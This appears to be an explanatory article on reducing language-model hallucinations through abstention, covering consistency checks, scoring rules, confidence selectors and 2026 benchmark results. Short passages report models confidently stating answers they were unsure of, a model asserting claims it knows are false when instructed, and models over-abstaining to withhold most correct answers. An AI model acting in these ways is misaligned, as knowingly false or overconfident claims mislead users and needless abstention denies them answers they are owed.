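They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The experiment used all the SimpleQA questions and four leading models from late 2025. Each pair below shows the average score without the consistency check, then with it.

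| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Score at L = 1, not stated | Score at L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

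At L = 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. GPT-5's figures when the scoring was not stated therefore imply that the check reduced its errors from about 44% of questions to about 14%. But a developer looking only at accuracy would see a fall from 0.49 to 0.42 and might reject the check. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

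The small gains in accuracy in the stated condition come from having a second attempt, not from abstaining. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains show that a developer can keep the same general technique without losing accuracy, but they don't show that a model can abstain without reducing accuracy.

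Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9, phrased as a reward of 75% or 90% of a point for abstaining. The models usually abstained more as the reward rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero on the scale where abstaining earns zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A model with calibrated confidence that followed the rule would have an expected score of at least zero, because its answers would be right at least 75% or 90% of the time. Since the scores were negative, the models were overconfident or didn't follow the instruction.

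One limitation is that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be for them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that tests without a stated rubric could measure whether a model judges for itself how serious errors are.

### Would people use a model that abstains?

Xing's strongest objection is commercial. Xing expects that many users would leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to 30% of queries. Xing saw a similar reaction in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people paid less attention to the display when it flagged uncertain measurements, even though the readings displayed with confidence were sometimes inaccurate.

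Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the preprint, but the figure can't come from the singleton bound, which doesn't measure what share of everyday queries ask for arbitrary facts. Still, the consistency check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the scoring was unstated, and a user who got no answer to those questions would have good reason to be annoyed. A model could reduce this problem by offering a guess and labelling it as one, but scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstaining leaves out that option.

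The other part of the objection is that estimating uncertainty requires more computation. The consistency check does, since it needs two answers and a judgment instead of one answer. OpenAI replies that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. In its example, a small model with no ability in Māori can report that, whereas a model with a little ability has to estimate how confident to be.

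Some methods need less computation. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model state its confidence along with its answer in a single pass. Their prompt also includes the payoffs and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. To see whether each abstention lost a correct answer, they then made the model guess at the questions it had declined. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts.

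| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, among answers given | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |

When simply told to admit uncertainty, the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, which made it the kind of product Xing warns about. A small Llama model given the same instruction abstained on 99.8% of the questions. The last two methods kept most of the correct answers. A plain threshold did slightly better than I-CALM on GPT-5 mini, but I-CALM did better on average across the three models tested.

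I-CALM gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. If p is the probability of being right, answering scores better than abstaining on average when 2p − 1 is above 0.4, which means p is above 70%. GPT-5 mini's answers were right only 64.5% of the time, so it still answered too often.

Xing accepts that the extra cost is worthwhile in medicine, finance and other fields where errors are expensive. For consumer products, the case against abstention is a prediction about what people will pay for and tolerate, which mathematics can't settle.

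### Training models to abstain

A model may answer a question despite internal signs that it shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared the highest score it gave any word that would begin an answer with the highest score it gave any word that would begin an abstention. The difference helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in every model, but on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

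Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Those in earlier layers made the model more likely to answer, and those in later layers made it less likely, but often by too little. A small separate program that read these components' activity made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did. But the unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked necessary information, and it may be harder for a model to detect that it never learned a fact.

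*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to improve the decision to answer or abstain in Qwen3-14B, an open model. The first trained the model itself with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on the threshold rule. The second left the model unchanged and trained a "selector" on 8,000 graded answers to decide which of the model's answers to show. The selector's only inputs were the question and the proposed answer.

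In the earlier experiments, training with a penalty for errors gave much better scores under the threshold rule than training that rewarded only correct answers, which supports the argument about incentives. But in the new experiments, refinements to reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across repeated runs.

Part of the difficulty is that the training method compares the reward for each sampled response with the average for other responses to the same question. In Terven and colleagues' version of the score, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention zero. If every response attempts an answer, raising t lowers all the rewards equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The penalty t therefore affects training only when at least one of the sampled responses is an abstention.

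The selector worked better than a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence. On TriviaQA, the filter let through answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, with 14.5% wrong. These figures combine results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Training the selector three times took less than two hours in total on one machine, and using it adds only one scoring step per answer.

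### Error rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests what models can recall and penalizes wrong guesses but not abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, gives a net score equal to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, while Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right. The published figures imply roughly the following results:

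| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. Fable's 69% means that when it doesn't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. It doesn't mean that most of Fable's answers are false.

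Leaving aside partial answers, Carbon is right about 93% of the time when it answers, and Fable about 76%. Carbon is better for someone who would rather get no answer than one with less than a 90% chance of being right. Fable gives more correct answers in total, so someone who can easily check them may prefer it.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require a large model. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, which means that 99% of its responses that weren't correct were partial answers or abstentions. This fits OpenAI's point that a model can abstain on questions beyond its knowledge even when that knowledge is small.

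Developers' own figures are harder to compare. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. It also changed the figure for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it corrected the figures to give its best estimate of performance. The 2% rate can't be compared with the 11% for Carbon unless both were measured on the same kind of questions, using the same definition of hallucination.

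Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that when answering factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Where the guarantee weakens

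The threshold rule guarantees accuracy only on the kinds of questions for which the confidence is calibrated. Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on TriviaQA and then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions:

| Threshold | Right among answers, TriviaQA | Right among answers, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 83.8% | 54.3% |
| 85% | 88.7% | 66.2% |

Accuracy exceeded the threshold on TriviaQA but fell well short of it on NQ-Open, where abstaining on everything would have scored better. Some of the shortfall comes from strict automatic grading. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting the reviewed responses brought the selector's NQ-Open score closer to zero but not above it.

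Even within a familiar set of questions, accuracy on particular topics can fall below the threshold unless developers have calibrated the model's confidence for those topics.

Hostile users can defeat the guarantee by asking only questions the model gets wrong, such as the 30 among the 600 at 95% confidence in the example above. Instructions can also lead a model to assert claims it knows are false. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing to do this than other recent Claude models when it judged the harm to be low.

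Long answers are a problem even for honest users, because the guarantee applies to each claim separately. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the whole answer has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of being free of errors. If the errors are spread as evenly as possible, every answer contains exactly one false claim, even though each claim's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

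Figures for an older OpenAI model show the same gap. AIgazine reports that about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. To be sure that at least 90% of its 20-claim answers contain no errors, a model needs an average confidence of 99.5% in each claim, because 20 × 0.5% = 10%. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. A model that can't reach that level can leave out its least certain claims, so the user gets a shorter answer instead of none.
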